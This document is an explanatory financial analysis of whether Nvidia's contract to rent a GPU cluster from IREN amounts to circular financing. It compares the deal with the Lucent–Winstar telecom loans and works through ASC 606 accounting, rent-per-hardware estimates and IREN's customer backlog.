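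Michael Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, has accused Nvidia of circular financing. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*, reports that he compares Nvidia to the network equipment maker Cisco. Cisco sold real equipment to real customers during the internet boom, but its shares lost most of their value when those customers stopped building. Burry's comparison therefore requires only that Nvidia's customers are buying more than they will be able to use profitably, even if all the sales are real.

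There is good evidence that share prices and loans depend on high expectations for AI. Vujčić writes that current share prices are based on very ambitious assumptions about earnings. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Fed figures in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such debt made up about 31 percent of the year's investment-grade bond issuance by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Eren (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also finds in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements are funding a growing share of AI construction.

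The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion of commitments by Nvidia and six other large companies that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. This figure is weaker evidence of circular financing than its size suggests. Greg Collins, who studies AI financing through company filings, recalculated it in his newsletter, *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and put guarantees for other companies at about 4 percent of the total. Most of the rest is the seven companies' own leases and orders. These commitments mainly show how much the companies plan to spend on themselves, though they could still cause trouble if AI revenue disappoints.

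Lenders also have less reason than shareholders to judge demand by Nvidia's revenue when a customer with strong credit is paying, as with IREN's Microsoft loan. The argument is stronger for loans to neoclouds whose customers are losing money, because those customers may depend on investors who follow Nvidia's sales closely.

Central banks have focused on how losses might spread. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI financing was linking more parts of the financial system, "making it more likely for stress in one area to propagate to another" (quoted in Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier data center debt. It put the largest US banks' exposure to big technology companies, data center developers, utilities and related borrowers at close to $1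 trillion. Lichtenberg reports that Fed governor Michael Barr warned that opacity can make a selloff worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

In a Fed survey of 23 financial firms and advisers in the autumn of 2026, 20 (87 percent) named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from half of those surveyed in May. The ECB sees parallels with both the dotcom and subprime bubbles (Lichtenberg 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

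So far, though, large falls in AI shares have not spread far. Companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week that November, and the Bank of England found limited effects on other markets. But share prices partly recovered, and a wave of defaults would hit lenders directly, so that week is weak evidence of how far the damage from defaults would spread.

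The central banks' warnings would also apply if Nvidia had never invested in a customer. Companies can borrow too much to meet demand that Nvidia did not finance, and their lenders would still lose money if that demand fell. Circular financing increases the danger if it leads companies to build more than they otherwise would or makes weak demand harder to notice.

### What critics say about IREN

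Critics have written far more about OpenAI and CoreWeave than about IREN. Collins is one of the few to single out the IREN deal as part of a pattern. *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares IREN with two other GPU buyers. Nvidia put $2 billion into CoreWeave and cash into Nebius, but according to the newsletter, IREN "paid nothing and booked the shares into the cost of the machines".

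That accounting detail makes IREN a poor fit for the usual accusation of circular financing. If IREN counts the shares as part of the cost of its machines, it is treating them as something extra it gives its supplier. Nvidia's investments in CoreWeave and Nebius gave those companies cash to spend, while the share right has so far given IREN none.

News coverage can make the IREN deal look more circular than it is by combining its parts. For example, Batycka's *IREN Nvidia deal signals $3.4B AI pivot* describes a $3.4 billion deal to deploy up to 5 gigawatts, but the $3.4 billion pays for a service that uses 60 megawatts. A reader who also saw the $2.1 billion share right reported as an investment could easily conclude that Nvidia was giving IREN $5.5 billion to fill 5 gigawatts with Nvidia's chips.

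A closer parallel is Nvidia's lease with Hut 8, a data center operator building a campus called Beacon Point in Texas. The Financial Times revealed in July 2026 that Nvidia was the unnamed tenant, according to the Korean news report *칩 팔기 위해 데이터센터 빌리는 엔비디아…고개드는 '순환금융' 우려* (박, 2026). Nvidia will rent two data centers with 704 megawatts of IT load for 15 years, for about $19.6 billion. Extensions could take the lease to 30 years and the total cost to $50.2 billion. Nvidia may use the space itself or sublet part of it to neoclouds such as CoreWeave.

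The Financial Times called Nvidia's deal with Hut 8 circular financing because Nvidia's promise to pay rent helps Hut 8 borrow for buildings that will hold Nvidia's GPUs. The same reasoning applies to IREN, which plans to borrow against Nvidia's payments. The IREN contract fits the definition better in one respect, because Nvidia's payments have to cover its own GPUs as well as the buildings and power that its rent to Hut 8 pays for. Largely for that reason, the payments to IREN come to at least $11.3 million a year per megawatt of IT load, compared with about $1.9 million for Hut 8.

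By that definition, the IREN contract is at least partly circular. It looks much less like vendor financing, because Nvidia is paying for a service and has not lent IREN money or guaranteed its debts. The contract helps IREN borrow, but so does IREN's contract with Microsoft, and nobody would call Microsoft's payments vendor financing. Calling the Nvidia contract round-tripping would require evidence that Nvidia had no use for the cluster, but Nvidia's large research budget and rising use of rented computing suggest that it does have a use for it.

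### Lucent, Nortel and the telecom crash

Critics usually compare Nvidia with the telecom equipment makers of the late 1990s. A 1996 law had opened American telecom markets to more competition, and dozens of new carriers wanted to build networks before they had many customers. Lucent and Nortel, the largest equipment makers in North America, lent them money to buy switches and fiber-optic gear. The equipment makers could report each sale soon after delivery, but the carriers had years to repay the loans.

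At the end of 2000, Lucent had commitments to lend its customers about $8.1 billion, and Nortel about $3.1 billion, according to commonly cited figures. Carriers had not borrowed all of this money. But Lucent's commitments equaled more than a fifth of its 1999 revenue, and many of the borrowers could not get enough money elsewhere.

Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, a young carrier that offered businesses wireless broadband. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, mostly to build a network with Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more. In its fiscal year ending that September, Lucent set aside more than $2 billion to cover bad debts and customer loans. Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001, though much of that came from writing down companies it had bought at the height of the boom.

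The loss of future orders hurt Lucent even more than the bad loans. By Tunguz's figures, its annual revenue fell from $37.92 billion in 1999 to $11.80 billion in 2002. That $26 billion drop was more than three times the total Lucent had promised to lend. Part of the drop came from spinning off large businesses, including the office phone maker Avaya, rather than from weaker demand. But carriers that had bought too much equipment during the boom had little reason to order more, whether or not Lucent had financed them.

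Some of Lucent's conduct was also deceptive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2004 that Lucent had improperly reported about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 fiscal year, partly by hiding side agreements with customers. Lucent settled without admitting the allegations. In a separate case over Winstar's bankruptcy, a US appeals court found in 2009 that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, which helped Lucent meet its sales targets. Lucent was able to do this because it was Winstar's lender, but the loans themselves were not fraudulent.

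### How IREN's contract compares

IREN resembles the telecom carriers in several ways. It was losing money when it signed, it is spending far more than it earns, and it needs loans to buy equipment it hopes to pay off over several years. Nvidia can report its sale once Dell takes the chips, long before IREN has earned back their cost. The share right gives Nvidia a financial interest in how much IREN installs, and Nvidia's support may encourage lenders to trust a company they would otherwise avoid.

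But the debts run in opposite directions. Winstar owed Lucent money, whereas Nvidia will owe IREN money as IREN provides the service.

| | Lucent and Winstar | Nvidia and IREN |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's commitment | Lend up to $2 billion | Pay about $3.4 billion for computing |
| Who uses the equipment | Winstar's customers | Nvidia |
| Supplier's direct loss if the customer fails | Unpaid loans | The computing, and perhaps any prepayment |
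| Effect on the supplier if the customer's prices fall | A greater risk of default | Nvidia pays more than the market price until 2032 |

If IREN failed, Nvidia would have to find another cluster for its researchers, but it would not have to write off a loan to IREN. IREN's lenders would bear more of the loss. Nvidia's main risk under the contract is that IREN performs well while computing gets cheaper. If rental prices halved just as the service began, Nvidia would overpay by about $340 million a year, or $1.7 billion over five years, which is small next to its profits. Lucent did not have comparable profits to absorb its losses when its customers began to fail.

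The contract is also too small to have much effect on Nvidia's sales. The estimated $1.2 billion of Nvidia products in IREN's Dell order equals about 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter. The $170 billion that Nvidia has reportedly committed to neoclouds equals about 37 percent of a year's revenue at that quarter's rate. Lucent's lending commitments were smaller relative to its sales, though the comparison is rough because Nvidia's total probably mixes purchases, investments and guarantees. Critics therefore seem to have better reason to worry about Nvidia's other deals than about this contract.

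Big technology companies also have far more cash than the telecom carriers did. 樊 reports that the Fed expects the pace of data center investment to overtake that of the telecom boom soon, but also notes that hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026. This should help IREN as long as Microsoft remains its largest customer, but it offers less protection to neoclouds that rely on AI start-ups.

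### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia gave its most detailed public answer before the IREN deal. In late November 2025 it emailed a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts denying that it engaged in vendor financing or invested in customers to inflate its revenue, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. The memo responded to both Burry and a newsletter that compared Nvidia with Lucent and with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. TechSpot identifies the newsletter's author as Shanaka Anslem Perera, the head of a company called Pet Express, who claimed that an algorithm had found irregularities in Nvidia's results.

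Nvidia also answered claims about its inventories, late payments by customers and lower profit margins on Blackwell, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* (2025). Late payments matter for the fraud allegation because a company that reports invented sales often ends up with invoices that nobody pays. Normal payment times would therefore be evidence against invented sales, but not against circular financing, since a customer can pay promptly with money its supplier gave it.

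Nvidia's flat denial of vendor financing was hard to defend. Yahoo Finance defines the term as suppliers investing in their customers or lending to them, and in the month of the denial Nvidia owned $3.3 billion of shares in CoreWeave, one of its customers. Burry and the short seller Jim Chanos, who profits when the companies he bets against lose value, were unconvinced.

Nvidia had a better argument about the size of its strategic investments. American Bazaar reports that Nvidia said in the memo that they were a small fraction of its revenue, and that AI start-ups raised most of their money from outside investors. The CoreWeave stake was worth only about 6 percent of the $57 billion in revenue that Nvidia had just reported for one quarter. This answered the charge that Nvidia was paying for most of its own sales. But Nvidia has since made much larger commitments, so the memo's figures are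 a poor defense of its position in late 2026.

Money from outside investors is also weaker evidence of independent demand than it appears, because some of them may invest only when Nvidia does. Dina reports that in October 2026 Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud that had tried and failed to list on the stock market. Public investors had apparently been unwilling to fund Firmus on acceptable terms. If Nvidia backs Firmus and outside investors follow, Nvidia's support will have influenced their decision.

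In the memo, Nvidia also argued that older GPUs remain valuable, saying that customers were still heavily using the A100, a model from 2020. This matters to lenders, who lose less when a borrower fails if they can sell or rent out its GPUs. IREN has rented out H100s again at higher prices, which supports Nvidia's point. But both examples come from a time of shortage, and a lender would most likely have to sell GPUs when many other companies were selling theirs.

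Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reports that Burry stood by his analysis. "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron," he replied, as quoted by American Bazaar. "It is clearly Cisco." Nvidia's best-supported denial was that it was not committing fraud, but Burry had not accused it of fraud. Zitron, in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, likewise mocks the company for spending thousands of words on how it differed from Enron.

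Even Tae Kim of Barron's, whom Zitron calls a huge Nvidia fan, wrote that the company should have published its reply in a filing with the securities regulator instead of emailing it to analysts as a memo. A filing would have reached all investors at once and exposed Nvidia to clearer legal consequences if the reply was misleading.

Nvidia's executives later became more open about financing customers. Huang described how it works at a Goldman Sachs event in 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Colette Kress spoke of getting "paid twice". By then Nvidia was defending the practice as good business. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that Nvidia is giving its chips away, but in making it Nvidia concedes that it puts its own money or credit behind customers.

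Huang also called neocloud demand "off the charts" in October 2026. If he was right, Nvidia had no need to pay neoclouds to buy its chips. Critics don't dispute that neoclouds want GPUs, but they question whether enough of the neoclouds' own customers will keep paying for the computing. Demand from neoclouds, which buy GPUs with other people's money, doesn't show whether those customers will.

Kress insisted in November that neoclouds find outside money, which partly answers the charge that Nvidia's own cash buys its chips. It is weaker evidence that lenders have judged demand for themselves, because they may agree to lend only because of Nvidia's guarantee.

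None of these replies was about IREN. Nvidia has a simpler defense of that contract, which is that it is buying computing for its own researchers and has lent IREN nothing. If Nvidia needs the cluster, the contract is an ordinary purchase from a company that is also its customer. But the GPUs in the cluster cannot count as evidence of outside demand, because they are for Nvidia's own use.

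## How much of the money comes back to Nvidia

Nvidia will pay IREN about $3.4 billion in rent and will probably receive about $1.2 billion from selling its products for the cluster. On that estimate, 35 cents of each dollar of rent comes back to Nvidia. The rest goes to other suppliers, running costs, interest and IREN. IREN published the rent and the total hardware bill, but the number of GPUs and Nvidia's share of the bill are estimates, and either could be off by a fifth.

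### The hardware bill

At the density IREN planned for its other air-cooled halls, 60 megawatts would hold nearly 25,000 GPUs. An earlier IREN order of 2,400 Blackwell GPUs cost about $130 million, or $54,000 each. At that price, 25,000 would cost about $1.3 billion. IREN's actual order from Dell in May 2026 came to about $1.6 billion.

Either the price had risen or, less likely, the cluster is larger than the density suggests. In March 2026, IREN agreed to pay Dell $3.5 billion for more than 50,000 B300s, a newer Blackwell model, according to Capital Brief's *IREN buys 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, to raise $8.5b in equity*. That is about $70,000 each. IREN (2026) said the B300s would go into air-cooled data centers at Mackenzie and Childress, so they are probably much like the GPUs for Nvidia's cluster.

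The table shows the price and rent per GPU for different numbers of GPUs bought with $1.6 billion. The rent assumes Nvidia pays $680 million a year for GPUs available around the clock.

| GPUs in the cluster | Hardware cost per GPU | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $80,000 | $3.88 |
| 22,900 | $70,000 | $3.39 |
| 25,000 | $64,000 | $3.11 |
| 30,000 | $53,300 | $2.59 |

The March price implies about 23,000 GPUs, and the density implies about 25,000. If the cluster had 30,000, IREN would have paid much less per GPU than it did two months earlier, which is hard to believe during a shortage.

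Nvidia receives only part of the $1.6 billion, because the order includes other companies' parts and Dell keeps a margin. But Nvidia makes the most expensive parts, and it sells network equipment as well as GPUs. If its products make up 60 to 85 percent of the order, it will receive between $1.0 billion and $1.4 billion, or 28 to 40 percent of the rent. The $1.2 billion estimate assumes that they make up 75 percent.

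### What the rent pays for

The breakdown below treats the rent as if it had to pay for all the equipment within five years. It assumes that direct costs are 15 percent of revenue and that IREN borrows the full $1.6 billion at 7.5 percent and repays it in five equal annual payments. That interest rate is midway between the rates on IREN's Microsoft and Mackenzie loans.

| Use of the rent | Amount over five years | Share of each dollar |
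|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's products | $1.2 billion | 35 cents |
| Dell and other equipment suppliers | $0.4 billion | 12 cents |
| Power, repairs and other direct costs | $0.5 billion | 15 cents |
| Interest on the equipment loan | $0.4 billion | 11 cents |
| Refit, buildings, head office, tax and profit | $0.9 billion | 27 cents |

The figure for direct costs fits IREN's recent results. Its AI cloud business had a gross margin of 86 percent in the quarter to September, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). Running all 60 megawatts nonstop would use about 526 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost $26 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 4 percent of the annual rent.

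Nvidia receives even more money from Microsoft's rent. If Nvidia's products also make up three-quarters of the $5.8 billion Dell order for Microsoft, Nvidia receives about $4.4 billion of the $9.7 billion Microsoft pays IREN, or 45 cents of each dollar. Any company that rents Nvidia GPUs indirectly pays for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's contract with IREN is unusual only because Nvidia is the one renting.

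IREN could also spend its profit from the contract on more Nvidia GPUs. If the whole $0.9 billion in the last row went on similar equipment, Nvidia would receive nearly $0.7 billion more, bringing the total that comes back to 55 cents of each dollar. That is far too high as a forecast, because the $0.9 billion also has to cover the refit, head office and tax. Borrowing could raise Nvidia's sales further. IREN financed 90 percent of the GPU cost at Mackenzie with a loan. On those terms, each dollar of its own money buys $10 of equipment, but the other $9 comes from lenders rather than from Nvidia's rent.

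### Does Nvidia pay too much?

If Nvidia pays more than the service is worth, the excess is a subsidy to a customer. Yearly rent per dollar of equipment is a better test of this than rent per GPU-hour, because IREN published the rent and the equipment cost, while the number of GPUs is uncertain. Nvidia pays $680 million a year to use $1.6 billion of equipment, or 43 cents per dollar.

| Contract or plan | Rent per GPU-hour | Yearly rent per dollar of hardware |
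|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2025 | $2.91 | 33 cents |
| IREN's plan for its B300s, March 2026 | $2.97 | 37 cents |
| Nvidia, May 2026, assuming 25,000 GPUs | $3.11 | 43 cents |
| Contracts for the B300s, by August 2026 | $3.56 | 45 cents |

The two rows for the B300s are estimates. IREN expected $1.8 billion of ARR from 74,000 air-cooled GPUs, including $0.5 billion from the contracts at Prince George. That leaves $1.3 billion for roughly 50,000 B300s. By August, IREN had contracts worth $4 billion a year for its 2026 capacity. Subtracting the Microsoft and Prince George contracts leaves nearly $1.6 billion. The estimate assumes that IREN had sold all the B300s by then, though IREN said only that its 2026 capacity was "largely sold out".

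Nvidia therefore pays about 14 percent more per dollar of hardware than IREN had planned to charge for similar GPUs, and slightly less than the rates other customers had agreed to by August. Some of the August contracts last only three years, and shorter contracts usually cost more per year. But Nvidia's price includes software and staff that some of those customers may not be getting.

The gap between Nvidia and Microsoft is also smaller than it looks. At 6 percent interest, Microsoft's prepayment saves IREN roughly $0.4 billion, or about 4 percent of Microsoft's contract price.

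Prices per megawatt give a similar result. Nvidia pays $11.3 million a year per gross megawatt, while Microsoft pays $6.5 million and IREN planned to charge $10 million for its other air-cooled halls. The air-cooled halls are the more useful comparison because liquid-cooled halls, like Microsoft's, hold fewer GPUs per gross megawatt.

IREN quotes its newer prices per megawatt of IT load, so comparing them with Nvidia's rent requires estimating how much power the rented equipment uses. An air-cooled server with eight Blackwell GPUs draws about 14 kilowatts at full load. With another 10% for networking and storage, 25,000 GPUs would need about 48 megawatts, so Nvidia's rent would be about $14 million per megawatt of IT load.

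IREN's other customers were paying about $12 million per megawatt per year at the end of September, mostly under older contracts. That figure subtracts Microsoft's first hall from the $1 billion of operating ARR and 93 megawatts of operating IT load that 金融界 reports. IREN told analysts in August that its prices for new five-year contracts had risen about 70 percent since November 2025. If they rose steadily from Microsoft's $9.7 million, they would have reached about $13.5 million when Nvidia signed in May, almost exactly Nvidia's estimated price.

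Later customers paid far more than Nvidia. By August IREN was charging over $20 million on three-year contracts and discussing prices of about $25 million. In November 金融界 reported a range of $22 million to $40 million for new contracts, though the top figure came from a short contract signed after the quarter ended. We can't tell from these later prices what was fair in May, but they make it unlikely that Nvidia agreed to pay more than anyone else would have.

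IREN's March plan is the benchmark least favorable to Nvidia, apart from Microsoft's much older price. At the plan's rate of 37 cents per dollar of hardware, the rent would total about $3.0 billion, so Nvidia would be overpaying by $0.4 billion, or an eighth. The extra service and the rise in prices between March and May probably explain most of the difference. For the contract to hide a subsidy of $1 billion or more, the market price in May would have to be lower than Microsoft's price six months earlier, but prices were rising.

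### When Nvidia records the sale and the rent

Nvidia records revenue when a buyer takes control of its products, which for this cluster probably means when Dell receives them. It then records the rent as an expense over about five years, as it uses the service.

The table shows the payments in billions of dollars. It assumes that Dell receives and pays for all the products in 2026, that the GPUs enter service at an even rate from January to June 2027, and that Nvidia pays nothing in advance. It leaves out the roughly $0.3 billion Nvidia spends on making the products.

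| Calendar year | Nvidia's product revenue | Nvidia's rent expense | Running total of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.20 | 0 | +1.20 |
| 2027 | 0 | 0.51 | +0.69 |
| 2028 | 0 | 0.68 | +0.01 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0.68 | −0.67 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0.68 | −1.35 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0.68 | −2.03 |
| 2032 | 0 | 0.17 | −2.20 |

Until about the end of 2028, Nvidia would have received more for the chips than it had paid in rent. The money it first receives therefore comes from IREN's lenders and shareholders rather than from its own rent, which later repays them. But if Nvidia prepaid half the equipment cost, as some of IREN's other customers do, $0.8 billion of its own money could help pay for the GPUs.

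The timing helps Nvidia's results at first, because the sale adds about $0.9 billion of gross profit in 2026 while nearly all the rent expense falls in later years. Nvidia uses the computing for research, so the rent should count as a research expense, which companies deduct after gross profit. The rent would therefore not affect Nvidia's revenue or gross margin, as long as the price was fair.

Critics could make a stronger case by comparing the rental with Nvidia owning the cluster. If Nvidia kept 25,000 of its own GPUs, it would record no sale. It would list them as equipment at roughly what they cost to make and spread that cost over their useful life. Under the rental deal, Nvidia reports $1.2 billion of revenue for GPUs that its own researchers will use. The revenue is legitimate because IREN buys the GPUs and bears the risk of owning them, but it is a poor measure of outside demand.

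Nvidia could get more money back from its other rented computing. If the companies that supply its $29 billion of cloud services also spend 35 percent of the rent on its products, Nvidia would receive about $10 billion from them. That is only about 2 percent of its annual revenue at the October 2026 rate, and it received some of the money in earlier years.

IREN, by contrast, lists the GPUs as equipment and records revenue as it provides the service. If it spreads the $1.6 billion cost evenly over five years, it will record $320 million a year in depreciation, the accounting cost of equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete.

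The contract could also count as a lease. US rules treat a contract as a lease if the customer controls how particular equipment is used. 金融界 divides IREN's $200 million of AI cloud revenue for the September quarter into $135 million from services and $65 million from leasing. The leasing income probably comes from Microsoft. IREN handed over the first hall partway through the quarter, and a fourth of the Microsoft contract would bring in about $121 million every three months at the full rate.

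If Nvidia's contract were also a lease, Nvidia would have to put its future payments on its balance sheet once the service began. Discounted at the 4.6 percent Nvidia paid on its June bonds, those payments would be worth up to about $3 billion, compared with the $4.3 billion of operating lease assets it had in April. But IREN will run the cluster as a managed service, which makes it less likely that Nvidia has the control over the equipment that lease accounting rules require. Nvidia also reports its cloud commitments separately from its leases.

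### Payments to a customer under ASC 606

Under ASC 606, the US accounting rule on revenue, a seller that pays its own customer must normally subtract the payment from its revenue. If it charges $100 for a product and hands back $20, it reports $80 of revenue. The main exception is a payment for a distinct good or service from the customer, meaning one that is useful to the seller separately from the sale.

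Applied to the IREN contract, the rule has three steps:

1. Nvidia decides whether the computing is a distinct service. It almost certainly is, because Nvidia could rent the same kind of cluster from a company that bought nothing from it.
2. Nvidia estimates the service's fair value, using prices such as those other customers pay for similar clusters.
3. Nvidia treats the rent up to that value as an ordinary purchase, and deducts anything above it from its product revenue.

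Suppose a fair rent was $3.0 billion, as in IREN's March plan. Nvidia would report $0.8 billion of product revenue instead of $1.2 billion, and $3.0 billion of rent instead of $3.4 billion. Its total profit over the life of the contract would not change. It would normally deduct the $0.4 billion from revenue when it made the sale, not when it paid the rent, because it had already promised to pay.

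If Nvidia could not reasonably estimate a fair value, the rule would require it to deduct the entire payment from revenue. The rent is nearly three times the estimated product sale, so the deduction would cancel all the revenue from that sale. But Nvidia should be able to estimate a fair value because there are many contracts for Blackwell GPUs. Its auditors would still have to judge which contracts were comparable, and that judgment is open to dispute when prices rise 70 percent in nine months.

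The accounting rule covers the price and whether the service is distinct, not whether Nvidia's contract helped IREN get a loan or whether IREN would have bought the GPUs without it. If Nvidia receives computing worth what it pays, the contract can pass the accounting test and still be circular.

ASC 606 still applies to the contract even though IREN buys Nvidia's products from Dell, because the rule also covers payments a seller makes to companies that buy its products from the seller's customers. Otherwise, a seller could avoid the rule by putting a distributor between itself and the buyer.

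Nvidia counts server makers such as Dell among its direct customers, so its sale is to Dell, at the price Dell pays. Dell takes on the risk that the IREN subsidiary that placed the order pays late or not at all, though IREN has guaranteed the debt. Nvidia's list of large direct customers doesn't show which GPUs ended up in a cluster that Nvidia rents.

### Accounting for the share right

The share right raises a different accounting problem because Nvidia is both IREN's customer and the maker of its GPUs. IREN could treat the right as an extra payment for GPUs or as a discount to a customer. Greg Collins wrote in his newsletter that IREN adds the value of the shares to the cost of its machines, which means it treats the right as an extra payment for GPUs.

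That choice fits the terms because the right vests as IREN installs Nvidia GPUs, regardless of who rents them. The full right was worth about $850 million to $1.1 billion on the Black–Scholes estimate for May. Spread over the 600,000 GPUs needed for full vesting, that adds roughly $1,400 to $1,800 to the cost of each GPU, which IREN would record as slightly higher depreciation. Companies normally value such a right on the day they grant it, so the later fall in IREN's share price would not necessarily reduce the cost.

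If IREN instead treated the right as a discount to Nvidia, it would report less revenue from the cloud contract. Deducting the right's full value would reduce that revenue to $2.3 billion, but most of the value depends on other customers' GPUs.

The right to IREN shares is an asset for Nvidia. Nvidia's April report lists $9.2 billion of warrants and convertible preferred stock in public companies, measured at fair value on 26 April, before the IREN deal. Nvidia records changes in the value of such holdings as "other income", not revenue, and would probably treat the IREN right the same way. If it valued the right as if it had fully vested, the fall in IREN's share price between May and early November would have caused a loss of roughly $700 million to $840 million.

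A loss of that size would be small next to Nvidia's recent gains on investments. In the April quarter, Nvidia had $15.9 billion in other income, nearly all of it from gains on shares. That was 23 percent of its profit before tax, so investors who look only at net income can mistake rising share prices for growth in chip sales. The gains came from all of Nvidia's shareholdings, including those in companies that are not neoclouds.

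The right could still affect Nvidia's revenue. ASC 606 requires a seller to count shares or share rights received from a customer as part of the sale price. If Nvidia concluded that it received IREN's right in return for GPUs, it would add the right's initial value to its product revenue as IREN met the vesting conditions. On the May estimate, that would raise Nvidia's revenue per GPU by 3 to 4 percent. Later changes in the right's value would still go to other income.

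### What 600,000 GPUs would cost

The 600,000 GPUs needed for full vesting would cost about $46 billion at the price per GPU that IREN pays for Microsoft's cluster, but air-cooled GPUs are cheaper. At $54,000 per GPU, including servers, the total would be about $32 billion. At the estimated $64,000 per GPU for Nvidia's cluster, it would be about $38 billion. Newer models may well cost more.

If Nvidia's products again made up three-quarters of the bill, Nvidia would sell IREN about $29 billion of them. The $2.1 billion Nvidia might invest in IREN would equal 7 percent of those sales. Even if IREN spent all of that investment and all $3.4 billion of rent on Nvidia's products, it would need other money to pay for more than 80 percent of them.

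IREN has already been raising such money. When it ordered the B300s in March, it also announced a plan to sell up to US$6 billion of new shares on the stock market, according to Capital Brief, whose headline gives the amount in Australian dollars. The proceeds were to help pay for GPUs, data centers and general expenses. The plan was almost three times as large as Nvidia's possible investment and did not depend on Nvidia buying anything.

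Nvidia's cluster accounts for only 15 percent of the $10.9 billion of equipment in the three large orders IREN placed with Dell between November 2025 and May 2026, and Microsoft's accounts for more than half. Some of IREN's smaller customers, including Cohere, Perplexity and Figure AI, have also raised money from Nvidia, so Nvidia's share of the funding is somewhat higher when this indirect funding is included. Most of the money for IREN's GPUs still has to come from customers, lenders and shareholders who expect a return from someone other than Nvidia.

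## Whether outside demand is strong enough, and who loses if it is not

At the end of September 2026, customers other than Nvidia accounted for about five-sixths of IREN's $20.3 billion backlog. In late 2026, IREN could probably have rented Nvidia's cluster to someone else for more than Nvidia will pay. It is much less certain that IREN could find good renters for those GPUs in 2029 if Nvidia left, or that its other customers can keep paying until then.

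### The customers in IREN's backlog

IREN divides its backlog into three groups, according to 金融界. One of them includes frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

| Customers | Backlog | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $9.6 billion | 47% |
| Nvidia | $3.4 billion | 17% |
| AI developers, frontier labs and resellers | $7.2 billion | 36% |

IREN put its backlog from customers with investment-grade credit at about $13 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia account for all of that, so few if any of its other customers can have an investment-grade rating.

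Those other customers are also the fastest-growing group. EconoTimes reported that the total backlog rose 22 percent in three months, so it must have been about $16.6 billion at the end of June. Microsoft and Nvidia accounted for roughly $13.1 billion of that, leaving $3.5 billion for everyone else. By the end of September, that $3.5 billion had doubled. Telecompaper's *Iren signs USD 2.8 bn in AI cloud contracts* describes one batch of multi-year contracts with AI developers, some for bare metal and some for managed services. After the quarter ended, IREN also agreed to expand its work with an unnamed frontier lab.

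This growth is good evidence that IREN does not depend on Nvidia to fill its data centers. It is weaker evidence that the revenue will last, because IREN is adding customers with poorer credit than its first two.

### GPU rents since late 2025

IREN's price for a five-year contract more than doubled in a year. The table applies IREN's prices to Nvidia's cluster, assuming the cluster has 48 megawatts of IT load.

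| Date of the price | Contract | Yearly price per IT megawatt | Yearly rent for 48 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Microsoft | $9.7 million | $0.47 billion |
| May 2026 | Nvidia (estimate) | $14 million | $0.68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Other five-year contracts | $17 million | $0.82 billion |
| After September 2026 | One five-year contract | $22 million | $1.06 billion |

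At the latest price, IREN would take in nearly $0.4 billion more each year from another customer than it will from Nvidia. The newer contracts may cover better GPUs, so the real difference could be smaller. Still, Nvidia appears to be paying less than late 2026 prices.

All these prices come from IREN, which has a reason to publicize its best contracts. Rents have also fallen sharply before. In 2023 cloud companies often charged around $8 an hour for an H100, and by late 2024 some charged about $2. Demand for AI grew throughout that period, but the supply of GPUs grew faster. IREN's recent H100 contract was at double the earlier price, so rents can also recover. These swings make it hard to predict what a five-year-old GPU will earn.

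Nvidia's accounts provide some evidence from outside IREN. Under its AI cloud agreements, Nvidia guarantees neoclouds some revenue, and its commitment shrinks as other customers rent the capacity. The total fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October, so neoclouds may have been finding customers. But the commitment also shrinks when Nvidia uses the capacity itself, and Nvidia had paused several of its deals by the end of August, so the drop alone can't show how much outside demand there was.

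Investors were less confident than GPU renters. In one week of October, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20 percent, and yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15 percent, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*. A yield that high means investors see a serious risk that CoreWeave won't repay them in full. They could see that risk even if they accepted that every GPU was in use, because a neocloud has to repay its debts in years when GPUs may no longer be scarce.

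### Whose money the other customers spend

Microsoft can pay IREN from the profits of an established business, but most AI start-ups lack such profits and pay for computing partly with investors' money. Peddie says many AI clouds and model makers are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support.

Nvidia is one of those investors. It has put money into several of IREN's smaller customers, and Parekh lists OpenAI and Anthropic among Nvidia's holdings. If IREN's unnamed frontier-lab customer is either of them, Nvidia owns shares in that customer too.

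Even so, Nvidia probably funds only a minority of IREN's backlog. If Nvidia had supplied a fifth of the money that the $7.2 billion group will pay, its contribution would be about $1.4 billion. Adding the cloud contract would bring Nvidia's share of the backlog to 24 percent. A fifth is a high estimate, since Nvidia usually invests alongside many others.

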